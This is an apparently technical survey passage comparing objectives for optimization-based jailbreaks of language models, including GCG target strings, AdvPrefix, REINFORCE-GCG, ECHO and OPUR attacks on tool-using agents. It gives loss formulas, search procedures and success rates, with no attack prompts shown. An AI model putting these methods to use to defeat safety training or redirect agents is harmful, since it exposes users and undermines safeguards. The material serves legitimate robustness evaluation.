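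The Gemma 1.1 7B case from Geisler and colleagues shows the same problem in a single attack. The model gave the target a probability of over 60%, which corresponds to a loss below 0.51, so the search had little left to improve. The model's continuation was still harmless, and Geisler and colleagues describe it as "almost mocking the attacker". The case isn't typical of that model, since the same attack got harmful answers to 63% of 200 HarmBench requests, according to HarmBench's classifier.

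Geisler and colleagues also report the reverse in a run on Llama 3 8B that optimized a judge's scores. By step 17, the model's greedy answer was harmful, although the affirmative target had become only slightly more likely. The target's loss then went back up while the sampled answers became more harmful. An attack that accepted only steps that lowered the target's loss would have rejected some of those steps.

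*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) provides some evidence that attacks with a lower target loss succeed more often. In this attack, language models write and revise the prompts, using a target-likelihood loss as feedback. Averaged over 50 tasks, successful attempts started and finished with a lower loss than failed ones, though the loss often stayed high in absolute terms. The loss is therefore useful for predicting which attempts will succeed, but part of the initial difference may come from the requests. A request that the model is only weakly trained to refuse would have a low loss and a high success rate under almost any prompt. GCG needs the loss to rank different suffixes for the same request, and an average across requests can't show whether it does.

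### Prefilling the target

Zhu and colleagues ruled out the search as the cause of the failures on Gemma 2. GCG's suffixes are gibberish, which might confuse a model into writing parodies, so the researchers instead prefilled the target after the plain request. Prefilling has the same effect on the opening as reducing the loss to zero.

Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's, because the models still gave many incomplete and unfaithful answers. This result is the clearest evidence against the affirmative target because it involves no optimizer, compute budget or suffix.

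The test assumes that a suffix affects only the opening. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that this is often untrue. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized on a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions, with and without the affirmative opening prefilled. If the suffixes only made that opening likely, they would have had no effect once it was in place, but many of them still raised the success rate above that of a neutral suffix of exclamation marks.

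Ben-Tov and colleagues then looked for the part of the model responsible. Between the user's message and the model's answer are a few fixed formatting tokens, which carry information from the prompt into the answer. When the researchers stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all successful attacks failed. With the answer's opening prefilled, the same intervention still undid more than 60% of the successes for most suffixes.

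A suffix can therefore change P(harm given prefix) as well as P(prefix), so the prefilling result is not an upper limit on GCG's success rate. Another gap in the objective is that two suffixes with the same loss can affect the rest of the answer differently, and GCG has no way to select the more effective one. Any effect on the rest of the answer is a by-product of making the opening likely.

Studies that compare loss with outcome can show that an attack may reach a low target loss without getting a harmful answer, but not that a different objective would do better. If Gemma 2 gave harmless answers after every possible opening, its low success rate under GCG would accurately measure its robustness. Finding out whether it does requires testing other objectives.

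### Larger and more recent models

The models in the GCG studies above have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Current open-weight models can be more than a hundred times larger, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) provide newer evidence on prefilling in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, but they don't measure GCG's loss.

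They tested 23 kinds of opening on 179 unambiguously harmful requests. For each kind, they prepared five versions per request and counted a success if any of the five led to a strongly harmful answer, according to two automated judges. The averages below cover six recent models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS 120B.

| Prefilled opening | Success in at least one of five attempts |
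|---|---|
| General agreement, such as "Sure, I can help you with that" | 19.6% |
| Agreement that names the request | 47.1% |
| Most successful of the 23 kinds | 73.7% |

GCG's usual target most resembles the agreement that names the request. Its 47.1% success rate is much higher than the results on the older models, but it counts a request as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. The average success rate of a single attempt can't be higher than 47.1%, so most single attempts failed, and it could be as low as 9.4% if only one attempt succeeded for each broken request. The scoring was also more generous for most of the reasoning models, because Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning stage and counted harmful content there even if the final answer was a refusal.

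These scoring issues can't fully explain the differences between openings, because every opening went through the same procedure on the same models. Opening with general agreement rarely led to harmful answers, while the most successful opening led to them for nearly three quarters of requests. The harmless answers that follow "Sure" therefore reflect the choice of opening as well as the model's safety training.

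## Experiments that change the target string

Several attacks keep the target-likelihood objective and change only the target string. Zhu and colleagues made the smallest such change on Llama 3 8B, which tends to open its responses with "Here". They shortened "Sure, here is" to "Here is", kept the restated request after it, and ran GCG again. The final loss was consistently lower, as expected if the old target was overconstrained, but the success rate stayed the same or rose slightly. A natural opening is easier to reach, but there was no particular reason to expect this one to change how the model continued.

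### How AdvPrefix chooses targets

AdvPrefix, the full method, selects openings separately for each model and request. These are openings that an attack can easily make the model write and that the model then tends to follow with a harmful answer.

AdvPrefix gets its candidate target strings from "uncensored" models, which other developers have fine-tuned not to refuse. These models write several answers to the request, and AdvPrefix cuts the answers off at various lengths. The decoding also uses the attacked model's token probabilities, which keeps the wording close to that model's style. AdvPrefix then adds variants, such as "Here's" for "Here is", and drops duplicates and anything that starts with a refusal.

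It measures two things about each remaining candidate opening t. The first is P(harm given t), estimated by prefilling t and having a judge label 25 random continuations. The attacker wants this probability under the finished attack prompt, which doesn't exist yet, so Zhu and colleagues substitute a simple hand-written prompt. Across four models and 50 requests, they found that success under the substitute correlated with the success of the finished attacks. The second is the negative log-likelihood of t under the initial prompt, before any search.

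These two criteria often conflict, because longer openings tend to do better under prefilling but are less likely to begin with. AdvPrefix combines them in a weighted sum, which amounts to ranking candidates by

score(t) = 20 × log P(harm given t) + log p(t | q, s₀),

where s₀ is the initial suffix and a higher score is better. With a weight of 1 instead of 20, the score would be roughly the log-probability that the unoptimized prompt produces a harmful answer beginning with t. Zhu and colleagues tuned the weight on a validation set, and the large value makes sense, because GCG can raise the probability of an opening but doesn't aim at what follows it. Suppose one opening leads to harm 80% of the time and has an initial log-probability of −30, while another leads to harm 20% of the time and starts at −10. Their scores are −34.5 and −42.2, so AdvPrefix prefers the first, although it is almost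 500 million times less likely at the start. Halving an opening's success under prefilling costs as much as making it a million times less likely.

It seems worth testing target strings separately on each model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) tested several kinds of prefilled opening on all 520 AdvBench requests. PrefillNewline was by far the best kind on Qwen, but on Llama and Gemma it did about as well as PrefillAcceptance. The best single kind succeeded on 77.1% of requests to Llama and 23.1% of requests to Gemma.

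### Several targets in one loss

AdvPrefix can also aim at a set T of openings at once, with the loss

L(s) = − log Σ p(t | q, s), summed over every t in T.

This has the same form as the ideal loss, but it sums over a handful of openings instead of all harmful answers. Zhu and colleagues use four openings and require that none be the beginning of another, because otherwise the sum would count some answers twice.

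Here too, the logarithm belongs outside the sum, and its position affects which swaps the search selects. If two openings have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0001, the model begins with one or the other 8.01% of the time. A swap that doubles the first probability raises this to 16.01%, while a swap that doubles the second raises it to only 8.02%. The sum of logarithms increases by 0.69 in both cases, so it ranks the two swaps equally. The logarithm of the sum increases by 0.69 for the first swap and by about 0.001 for the second.

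The same preference appears in the gradient:

The gradient of the log of the total probability of a set of target strings is a weighted average of the gradients of each target's log probability: ∇ log Σ p(t | q, s) = Σ w(t) ∇ log p(t | q, s). The weight w(t) = p(t | q, s) / Σ p(t′ | q, s) is target t's share of the total probability.

Each opening's likelihood gradient is weighted by that opening's current share of the total. In the example, the first opening has a weight of 0.999. If the search makes the second one more likely, the weights shift towards it. This is the reweighting identity applied to a judge that scores an answer 1 if it begins with one of the chosen openings and 0 otherwise. The attack can therefore switch between openings during the search, but only among the four chosen at the start.

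### Results on four models

Zhu and colleagues used the same GCG search for both objectives, with 1,000 steps and 512 candidates per step, and averaged each success rate over four runs on 50 AdvBench requests. The attack either added a 40-token suffix to the request or generated an entire 40-token prompt. The old target's results are repeated from the breakdown of failures for comparison.

| Model | Suffix, old target | Suffix, one chosen target | Suffix, four chosen targets | Whole prompt, old target | Whole prompt, one chosen target |
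|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 38.6% | 37.5% | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 7.4% | 51.2% |

Two pairs of attack success rates are cited for Llama 3, and both are correct. When the attack optimized a 40-token suffix, success rose from 16% with the old target to 70% with four chosen targets. When it optimized the whole prompt, success rose from 14% with the old target to 80% with one chosen target. Zhu and colleagues give the second pair in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025. Comparing 16% with 80% would mix the effect of a better target with that of letting the attack leave out the original request. That extra freedom didn't help with the old target, where success fell by two points, but it added about ten points once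 the target was better.

Choosing the targets well produced most of the gain, and combining them mattered less. Using four targets instead of one added 15 points on Llama 3.1 with a 20-token suffix, but on the other three models the difference was at most about two points at either suffix length.

The failures also changed as the theory predicts. With 20-token suffixes, the harmful share of answers that weren't direct refusals rose from 47% to 80% on Llama 2, from 24% to 72% on Llama 3, from 32% to 55% on Llama 3.1 and from 12% to 51% on Gemma 2. These shares are calculated from the figures for one chosen target. Direct refusals on Gemma 2 rose from 4% to 17%, so the chosen openings were evidently harder to elicit from that model than the old one. The attack still succeeded almost four times as often because the text after the opening was more often harmful.

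Changing the target also made longer suffixes useful. With one chosen target, doubling the suffix length added 15 points on Llama 3 and 9 each on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where it had added nothing under the old target. Extra optimization now produced harmful answers more often, as it should with a better proxy.

A weakness of the experiment is that the same judge chose the targets and scored the finished attacks, so AdvPrefix might have favored targets that benefit from that judge's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues rescored the whole-prompt results with three other judges. The chosen target did better than the old one under all three, though the size of the improvement varied. On Llama 3, it reached 82% to 84%, against 15% to 38% for the old one. On Gemma 2, it reached 64% to 71%, against 9% to 22%.

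The new target also helped a different search. AutoDAN, an attack that Zhu had earlier built with other collaborators, writes a prompt using both guided decoding and search. The new target raised its success rate from 5.2% to 77.9% on Llama 3 and from 19.7% to 36.0% on Gemma 2. In both experiments, the gain was smallest on Llama 3.1. With a whole prompt to work with, both searches already succeeded on about half the requests under the old target, and the new one added only 9 to 12 percentage points.

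Selecting targets also requires sampling a separate set of continuations for each candidate, and a count of GCG steps does not include this compute. An attacker does this once for each model and request, and can reuse the targets afterwards.

### Longer and looser templates

AdvPrefix picks its targets by measurement, whereas earlier work tried to improve the wording by hand. I-GCG, which Jia and colleagues published in 2025, uses a longer template in which the model also describes its own output as harmful before it addresses the request. The loss is still − log p(t′ | q, s), where t′ is the longer target string. The extra clause presumably makes a harmless continuation less natural, but Xu and colleagues argue that having the model call its output harmful conflicts with its safety training and may lower the success rate.

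I-GCG, which changes the target template, succeeded on 100% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 54% for GCG. It also reached 100% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, where GCG reached 92% and 98%. These results don't isolate the effect of the template, because I-GCG also changes the search. It can update several suffix positions in one step, and it starts difficult requests from suffixes found on easier ones.

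The ranking of GCG and I-GCG reverses in *Breadth Beats Depth*, which optimizes one suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tests it on 200. On Llama 2 7B, GCG reached 43.7% and I-GCG 29.8%. A third attack, GJO, reached 64.3%. Unlike I-GCG, which tightens the target, GJO loosens it by removing constraints on the pattern of the response and on the target's last tokens. All three attacks used the same suffix length, number of steps and judge.

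Overconstraint would produce this order, because a single suffix has to make a separate target likely for every request, and each additional fixed phrase makes that harder. The comparison doesn't prove that overconstraint is the cause, since the attacks differ in more than their targets. Still, a template that looks ideal for attacking Llama 2 on AdvBench can be a handicap on other models or datasets.

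### Penalizing refusals and harmless answers

Another approach is to tell the search what the model should not write. DSN, short for "Don't Say No", is a 2024 attack by Zhou and Wang that adds refusal suppression to the usual objective. One way to write a loss of this kind is

L(s) = − log p(t | q, s) − α log(1 − p(r | q, s)),

where r is a typical refusal and α sets the weight of the new term. If the refusal's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the logarithm part of that term falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The loss improves even if the probability goes to openings other than the target, so harmful answers that begin in some other way are no longer worthless to the search. A joke or a parody isn't a refusal, however, and gets the same credit. On Gemma 2, where GCG had already brought direct refusals down to about 4%, a term like this would have very little left to do.

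TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, puts the penalty after the target instead. It first collects refusals by sending the model the request with random suffixes. Its first-stage loss is

L₁(s) = − log p(t | q, s) + α log p(r | q, s, t),

where r is now one of the collected refusals and the second term is its log-probability once the model has already written the target. The attack works through the refusals one at a time, moving to the next when progress stops. This deals with answers that agree and then back out.

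At every step, TAO-Attack also generates the model's actual answer and compares its opening with the target. When the two overlap enough, it switches to

L₂(s) = − log p(t | q, s) + β log p(c | q, s, t′),

where t′ is the opening the model wrote and c is the rest of its answer. Lowering the second term makes the current continuation less likely. Xu and colleagues have in mind answers that only look harmful, such as code that names a dangerous function and then implements it safely. If refusals reappear for several steps in a row, the attack goes back to the first stage.

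The second stage is closer to the real goal than anything else in this family because it responds to what the model writes, but it is still crude. The formula doesn't measure harm, so if the attack continued after succeeding, it would push the model away from a harmful continuation just as readily. It also penalizes only one of an enormous number of harmless texts, so the model may simply write a different parody. Penalizing log p directly is also a problem because log p has no lower limit. Cutting a refusal's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion lowers L₁ by 11.5α but barely changes the model's behaviour.

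TAO-Attack and I-GCG both reached 100% on Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, so we can't tell from those success rates whether the two-stage loss improves on a richer template. TAO-Attack also changes the search. It shortlists swaps by how well they align with the gradient's direction before considering their size, and Xu and colleagues credit this with higher success and fewer steps. The improvement over GCG's 54% on Llama 2 therefore comes from the loss and the search together. All three models date from 2023, and harder models would have been more informative.

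### One suffix for many requests

When a single suffix has to work on many requests, the usual objective is the average of their target losses. *Breadth Beats Depth* argues that this average rewards further progress on requests where the attack already works. The target loss on an easy request can keep falling long after the model has started to comply, so the optimizer keeps working on that request. An image classifier's loss, by contrast, contributes little once the attack on an example has succeeded.

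Suppose two suffixes have these invented losses on five requests.

| | Losses on five requests | Average | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix E | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| Suffix F | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 2.5 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

A loss below 0.69 guarantees the target under greedy decoding. F reaches a loss below that threshold on four requests and E on three, but E has the lower average loss because it makes three easy targets nearly certain.

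The method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, called BOSS, adds a tail-focused loss, which is the last column of the table in general form:

L_tail(s) = (1/|W|) Σ L_q(s), summed over the requests q in W,

where L_q(s) is the target loss on request q and W is a fixed fraction of the training requests, those with the highest losses under s. BOSS uses it only to choose among finished suffixes. The search inside each run still lowers the ordinary average. To be eligible, a suffix must bring nearly as many requests below a set loss as the best suffix available does. BOSS then ranks the eligible ones by a weighted combination of the average loss and the tail loss.

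BOSS also divides the 500-step search budget among several runs instead of using it all on one. It makes ten runs of 30 steps, selects four of the resulting suffixes, continues each for 50 more steps, and picks the final suffix from all 14. The success rates below are for Llama 2 7B, averaged over three random seeds.

| Attack | Original search | Broad search, winner picked by average loss | Broad search, winner picked by the new ranking |
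|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 82.7% |

GCG's gain from 43.7% to 78.7% comes from both a new search and a new objective. The last two columns separate these effects because they use the same broad search and the same rule for deciding which runs to continue, and differ only in how they pick the final suffix. Changing that choice alone added 24 points for GCG, 15 for I-GCG and 6 for GJO. These are large gains for a choice among 14 suffixes, and they agree with Liao and Sun's finding that GCG often tries a suffix that works but returns a different one. However, the ranking has three parts, and these figures don't separate the effect of the tail loss from that of the eligibility rule.

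BOSS keeps the same target string. It makes the affirmative opening likely on more requests but doesn't control what the model writes after it. With BOSS, the suffixes found on Llama 2 also worked better on most other models. GCG's success rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma 7B.

### How far the robustness depended on one phrase

That last figure doesn't show that Gemma 7B is robust. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) had already reached 100% on the same model, with GPT-4 as the judge, by maximizing the probability of a single target token such as "Sure". They put the request into a hand-designed prompt, sometimes adapted to the model, and used random search to optimize a suffix, with restarts where needed. The same method reached 100% on Llama 3 8B and on R2D2, a model whose developers had trained it specifically against GCG.

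So an attack can still succeed with the affirmative target. A well-made prompt around the request can presumably change what the model does after "Sure", and then the target is a good enough proxy for compliance. Low success rates under GCG come from combining that target with a bare request and a gibberish string. Changing either the target or the prompt can be enough to jailbreak the model.

The AdvPrefix experiments are the best evidence here that the target itself mattered, because they changed the target and kept the search the same. On Llama 3, with the same suffix length, the search failed on about 84% of requests when the target was "Sure, here is" and on 30% with a different phrasing. More than half of the robustness that the standard test would have measured was therefore specific to "Sure, here is". Zhu and colleagues conjecture that developers trained the model on the standard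 openings. Whether or not they did, its resistance didn't carry over to other wordings. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1, and Gemma 2 still withstood about half the attacks.

A defender can reply that AdvPrefix still guesses the target, even if it guesses better. It chooses targets before the search begins, from continuations of a prompt that differs from the final attack prompt, and the finished suffix can change how the model continues. The list of openings can also become outdated. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers use their openings in fine-tuning. If a developer did so, rerunning the attack with the same list might give a reassuringly low success rate for the same reason that "Sure, here is" once did.

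This reply hardly matters for high success rates, because a harmful answer counts against the model whichever target led to it. It does matter for low ones, so nobody should certify a defence based only on a fixed list of openings, however carefully chosen. Geisler and colleagues avoid such a list by scoring the answers the model gives during the search, and report that this doubled the success rate on Llama 3.

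## Experiments that score the model's actual answers

An attack that scores the model's answers during the search doesn't have to rely on a target guessed in advance. Geisler and colleagues presented such an attack at ICML 2025 and called it REINFORCE-GCG, after the gradient estimator it uses. At every step, it generates a few answers to the current prompt and scores each one with a judge. It then looks for a token swap that makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. It keeps the suffix length, number of candidates and number of steps from ordinary GCG.

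### Turning scores into weights

Suppose the attack has K answers y₁, …, y_K to the current prompt, with judge scores r₁, …, r_K between 0 and 1. Leaving aside some refinements, the loss is

L(s) = − Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, s), summed over the K answers,

where

wᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ rⱼ, summed over every j except i.

Each answer's weight is its score minus the average score of the other answers, which is why the estimator is called leave-one-out. Lowering the loss makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely.

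Suppose one harmful answer scores 1 and two harmless answers score 0. Each answer's weight is its score minus the average of the other two scores, so the harmful answer has a weight of 1 − 0 = 1 and each harmless answer has a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A swap that raises the harmful answer's log-probability by 2 lowers the loss by 2. A swap that leaves the harmful answer's log-probability unchanged but lowers that of each harmless answer by 2 also lowers the loss by 2.

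Without the subtraction, the weights would be 1, 0 and 0, and the search would get no information from the refusals. The subtraction makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and it does not bias the estimate if the answers are independent samples from the model, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own answers.

If all the answers get the same score, their weights are zero, so the search gets no guidance when the model refuses every time. Geisler and colleagues therefore include a constant of 0.1 in the baseline, as if it were the score of one more answer. This changes the weights for scores of 1, 0 and 0 to about 0.97, −0.37 and −0.37. Three refusals get about −0.03 each, which pushes the search away from all of them, and three fully harmful answers get 0.30 each.

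The scores come from HarmBench's classifier, which reads the original request and the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is harmful. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and the most likely alternative. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. Nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, so they give little indication of whether the search is near success. To get more fine-grained feedback, REINFORCE-GCG also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer.

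### Four kinds of answer

A large random sample of answers would be too expensive at every step, so the attack uses at most four, and it chooses most of them deliberately:

- a seed, which is a ready-made text, normally HarmBench's affirmative target, that the model then continues to 128 tokens
- a random answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.7
- the greedy answer
- the likeliest harmful answer that the model has given so far in the run, if there has been one

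The seed matters most at the start, when the random and greedy answers are nearly always refusals. Refusals score 0 and only steer the search away from refusing, which isn't enough because a model can avoid refusing by giving an irrelevant answer, such as a joke. The attack gives the seed's original text a score of at least 0.5, regardless of the judge's score, and the leave-one-out weights are then 0.5 for the seed and −0.25 for each refusal. At this stage the objective is the old affirmative target plus a penalty on refusals. The penalty is much like DSN's, except that it applies to the refusals the model is currently giving.

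Once the model produces a harmful answer, that answer outweighs the hand-written seed. With the seed scored at 0.5, two refusals at 0 and a retained harmful answer at 1, the weights are 0.17, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.83, so the harmful answer counts five times as much as the seed. In the Llama 3 8B run where the greedy answer turned harmful at step 17, a random answer had turned harmful at step 7, and the attack had been using it as a target since then.

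Two further rules deal with long answers. The first token has five times the weight of the 128th, because early tokens have more influence on what follows. When two answers share an opening, the shared tokens get the higher of the two scores. Without this rule, if two answers both began "Sure, here is a recipe" but only one gave the recipe, the search would be both raising and lowering the probability of the same five words.

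### What a step costs

REINFORCE-GCG generates answers only for the current prompt, because generating them for all 512 candidates would be too slow. It then holds those answers and their scores fixed, and computes how likely the model would be to give each answer under each candidate prompt. Within a single step, this is still a target-likelihood objective, but with several weighted targets instead of one. These targets come from the model and change as the search proceeds, as the gradient identity implies they should.

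An ordinary GCG step on Llama 3 takes 1.3 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. Geisler and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds for a REINFORCE-GCG step when the answers are short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they are long and harmful. Of those 13.2 seconds, computing the probabilities of 128-token answers under 512 candidates takes 8.9, and the judge takes only 0.6. At the slowest rate, 500 steps would take an hour and 50 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for ordinary GCG.

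The new objective therefore uses far more compute for the same number of steps. To account for this, Geisler and colleagues also ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps on 50 requests and compared the attacks by elapsed time. On Llama 3, the new objective did better at most running times, so extra compute doesn't explain its advantage there.

### Results on undefended models

The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests, with one run per request, and evaluated only the greedy answer. HarmBench's classifier judged these answers and also supplied the scores during the GCG runs. The table includes PGD, which adjusts mixtures of tokens, with the same change of objective.

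| Model | GCG, affirmative target | GCG, scored answers | PGD, affirmative target | PGD, scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With GCG, every model gave harmful answers to more requests. The success rate doubled on Llama 3 and rose from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. In some of the successful attacks, the model refuses in the first few sentences and then complies. A loss computed only on the opening of the answer would have led the attack to discard those prompts.

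PGD on Llama 2 is the exception. Its success rate rose only from 17% to 22% (34 requests to 44), and the standard error of that difference is about four points, so the increase could be chance. A likely explanation for the small gain is that the new objective depends on the search occasionally eliciting a harmful answer. If it never elicits one, the seed remains the only positive example and the objective stays close to the affirmative target.

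Geisler and colleagues also gave ordinary GCG the targets that AdvPrefix selects for Llama 3, and used the same targets as seeds for their own attack. This comparison bears on how much of GCG's gain depends on scoring answers.

| Objective on Llama 3 8B | Affirmative text | AdvPrefix text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | 35% | 70% |
| Scored answers, with the text as seed | 73% | 81% |

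A well-chosen fixed target did almost as well as scored answers with the affirmative seed (70% against 73%, a difference of about six requests out of 200). On this model, then, the phrase "Sure, here is" was the main problem, and using target likelihood as the objective was a much smaller one. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. The gap between the two methods is much wider when circuit breakers protect the model.

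Choosing targets with AdvPrefix also took time, around five minutes per request on two H100s. That is nearly half as long as an ordinary 500-step GCG run takes on one H100.

The gain is harder to interpret because the two attacks choose their final prompts differently. REINFORCE-GCG tracks the judge's scores throughout the run and returns the best-scoring prompt, with a heavy penalty for any prompt whose greedy answer was harmless. Ordinary GCG chooses without a judge. Liao and Sun found that GCG had often tried a working suffix but returned a failing one, so some of the improvement may come from a better final choice rather than a better search. Running ordinary GCG and letting the judge choose among the prompts it passed through would separate the two effects.

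### Which answers do the work

Geisler and colleagues added the parts of the objective one at a time on Llama 3.

| Answers in the loss | ASR |
|---|---|
| Seed only (ordinary GCG) | 35% |
| Random answer added | 36% |
| Seed also continued to 128 tokens | 34% |
| Retained harmful answer added | 56% |
| Greedy answer added | 73% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The ablations used 50 requests, but the 35% and 73% figures appear to come from the main experiment, which used 200. Both match its results, and neither corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 50. The middle rows have a standard error of about seven points, but the rise from 34% to 56% is probably not due to chance alone.

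Using a single random answer did not help by itself. Early in the search, the answer is nearly always a refusal, and when it is harmful, the next step replaces it with a new sample. Keeping the harmful answer did help, as it gives the attack a lasting target that the model has already produced. This resembles AdvPrefix, except that the attack finds the target text during the search.

The gain from including the greedy answer in the objective has a simpler explanation. The evaluation scores that answer, so the objective directly targets what is being measured. The gain might be smaller if the evaluation used sampled answers.

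The scores were also useful without the gradient. In the comparison of proposal and selection rules, swaps proposed at random and chosen by the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Geisler and colleagues conclude that random-search attacks, which usually maximize the probability of "Sure" or something similar, could also use the objective.

### Changing only the scorer

*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with a search that uses no gradients. The attack, also called ECHO, rewrites the request itself through small word-level edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring words. It keeps the ten best prompts at each step, tries five edits of each, and stops after 20 steps, for a maximum of 1,000 queries per request. A small model called HarmSig scores each answer from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 answers from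 earlier jailbreak attempts to predict the average rating of three larger judges.

They then kept the search and replaced HarmSig with other scorers, on 100 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B.

| What guides the search | HarmBench success | Mean StrongREJECT score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% | 0.06 | 74.0 |
| Share of the request's words found in the answer | 2% | 0.10 | 74.5 |
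| Likelihood of "Sure, here is" | 8% | 0.25 | 81.9 |
| HarmSig | 59% | 0.79 | 81.8 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than most, because every row uses the same edits and search procedure. The difference is also very large, at 51 requests out of 100. Several details favour HarmSig, though, and need checking.

Before the experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned how often the search makes each kind of edit to get high HarmSig scores. All four scorers then used those frequencies. A simpler version of the search, without the tuned frequencies, the rule that preserves the request's keywords, or the memory of the best prompts found, still reached 48% when guided by HarmSig. Tuning therefore contributed at most a modest part of the gap, unless the likelihood score would have gained far more from its own tuning than HarmSig did.

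The stopping rule could have been a bigger problem, because it could end the search before it had made much progress. ECHO stops as soon as any prompt scores 0.8. To put the likelihood of "Sure, here is" on the same scale, Wu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, added 5, and applied the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The result reaches 0.8 when the average log-probability is −3.61, or a probability of 2.7% per token. If the opening has four tokens, the model would then write it about once in two million answers.

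Wu and colleagues don't state whether the rule applied to the other scorers, but the running times suggest that it didn't. Under the rule, the search that used random scores between 0 and 1 would almost certainly have passed 0.8 within the first two steps and stopped early. It took 74 seconds, nearly as long as the others. The likelihood search took slightly longer than HarmSig's. All four searches therefore seem to have run for most or all of their 20 steps.

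The likelihood scorer is also a weak version of GCG's objective. Its target ends after "Sure, here is", whereas GCG's also restates the request, which Zou and colleagues added because many irrelevant prompts make "Sure" likely too. As with REINFORCE-GCG, the scorer both guides the search and selects the winner. HarmSig selects it by scoring as many as 1,000 answers, while the likelihood score selects it without regard to any answer. Scoring the answers from the likelihood-guided search with HarmSig would show how many successes that search found but did not select.

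Random variation matters less. When Wu and colleagues reran ECHO on the same 100 requests for another experiment, it succeeded on 67% instead of 59%. That 8-point difference equals the likelihood scorer's entire success rate, but it is much smaller than the 51-point gap between the scorers, so the direction of the result is secure. The sevenfold ratio is specific to this search, this wording of the target and a model from 2023.

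HarmSig scores only the answer, not how well it matches the request, so a harmful answer to a different question would score just as well. Only the rule about keywords keeps the search on topic.

ECHO's top prompt succeeded on 53% to 72% of the 520 AdvBench requests, depending on which of five open-weight models it attacked. Counting a request as broken if any of its 25 best prompts worked raised the range to 75% to 89%. Wu and colleagues also sent the prompts they had found on Llama 2, unchanged, to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that outsiders can reach only through its interface. The top prompt never succeeded on any of 100 requests, and at least one of the best 25 succeeded on 10%. They sent no prompts from the likelihood-guided search, so this result measures how far ECHO's prompts transfer and can't be used to compare objectives.

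### Agents, where the target is an action

A language-model agent reasons in text and then acts by calling a tool, such as a web search or a bank transfer. An attacker who wants one particular call can easily recognize success by checking whether the tool's name appears as the agent's action. But a fixed target is awkward to position, because the call comes after reasoning that the attacker can't know in advance.

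Xu, Wang and colleagues, who proved the gradient identity, built an attack for this setting called OPUR. It raises the likelihood of a target action without using a judge, but takes the text around that action from the agent's own responses. At each step, the agent writes up to three responses. OPUR looks for places in them where the target action would nearly fit, inserts it there, and searches for a suffix that makes the action more likely given the reasoning before it.

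To measure fit, OPUR goes through the action's tokens in order and counts how many are the model's top prediction, stopping at the first miss. It adds the average probability of the tokens up to and including that miss, then divides the sum by the action's total number of tokens plus one. If the action has four tokens, the first two are top predictions but the third isn't, and these three have probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is (2 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.5. OPUR samples positions at random, with higher-scoring positions more likely to be chosen, so that one response doesn't determine the whole search.

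Xu, Wang and colleagues compared it with GCG and REINFORCE-GCG on three benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In InjecAgent, the attacker hides an instruction in text that a tool returns, and in WebShop, the attacker edits a product listing so that the agent picks the wrong product. The final test sampled a single response from the agent.

| Model and benchmark | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | OPUR, one response per step | OPUR, three responses per step |
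|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentHarm | 37.5% | – | 56.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, InjecAgent | 30% | 47% | 46% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebShop | 0% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B, AgentHarm | 89.2% | 98.3% | 99.4% | – |
| Ministral 8B, InjecAgent | 31% | 38% | 30% | 40% |
| Ministral 8B, WebShop | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.7% | 36.7% |

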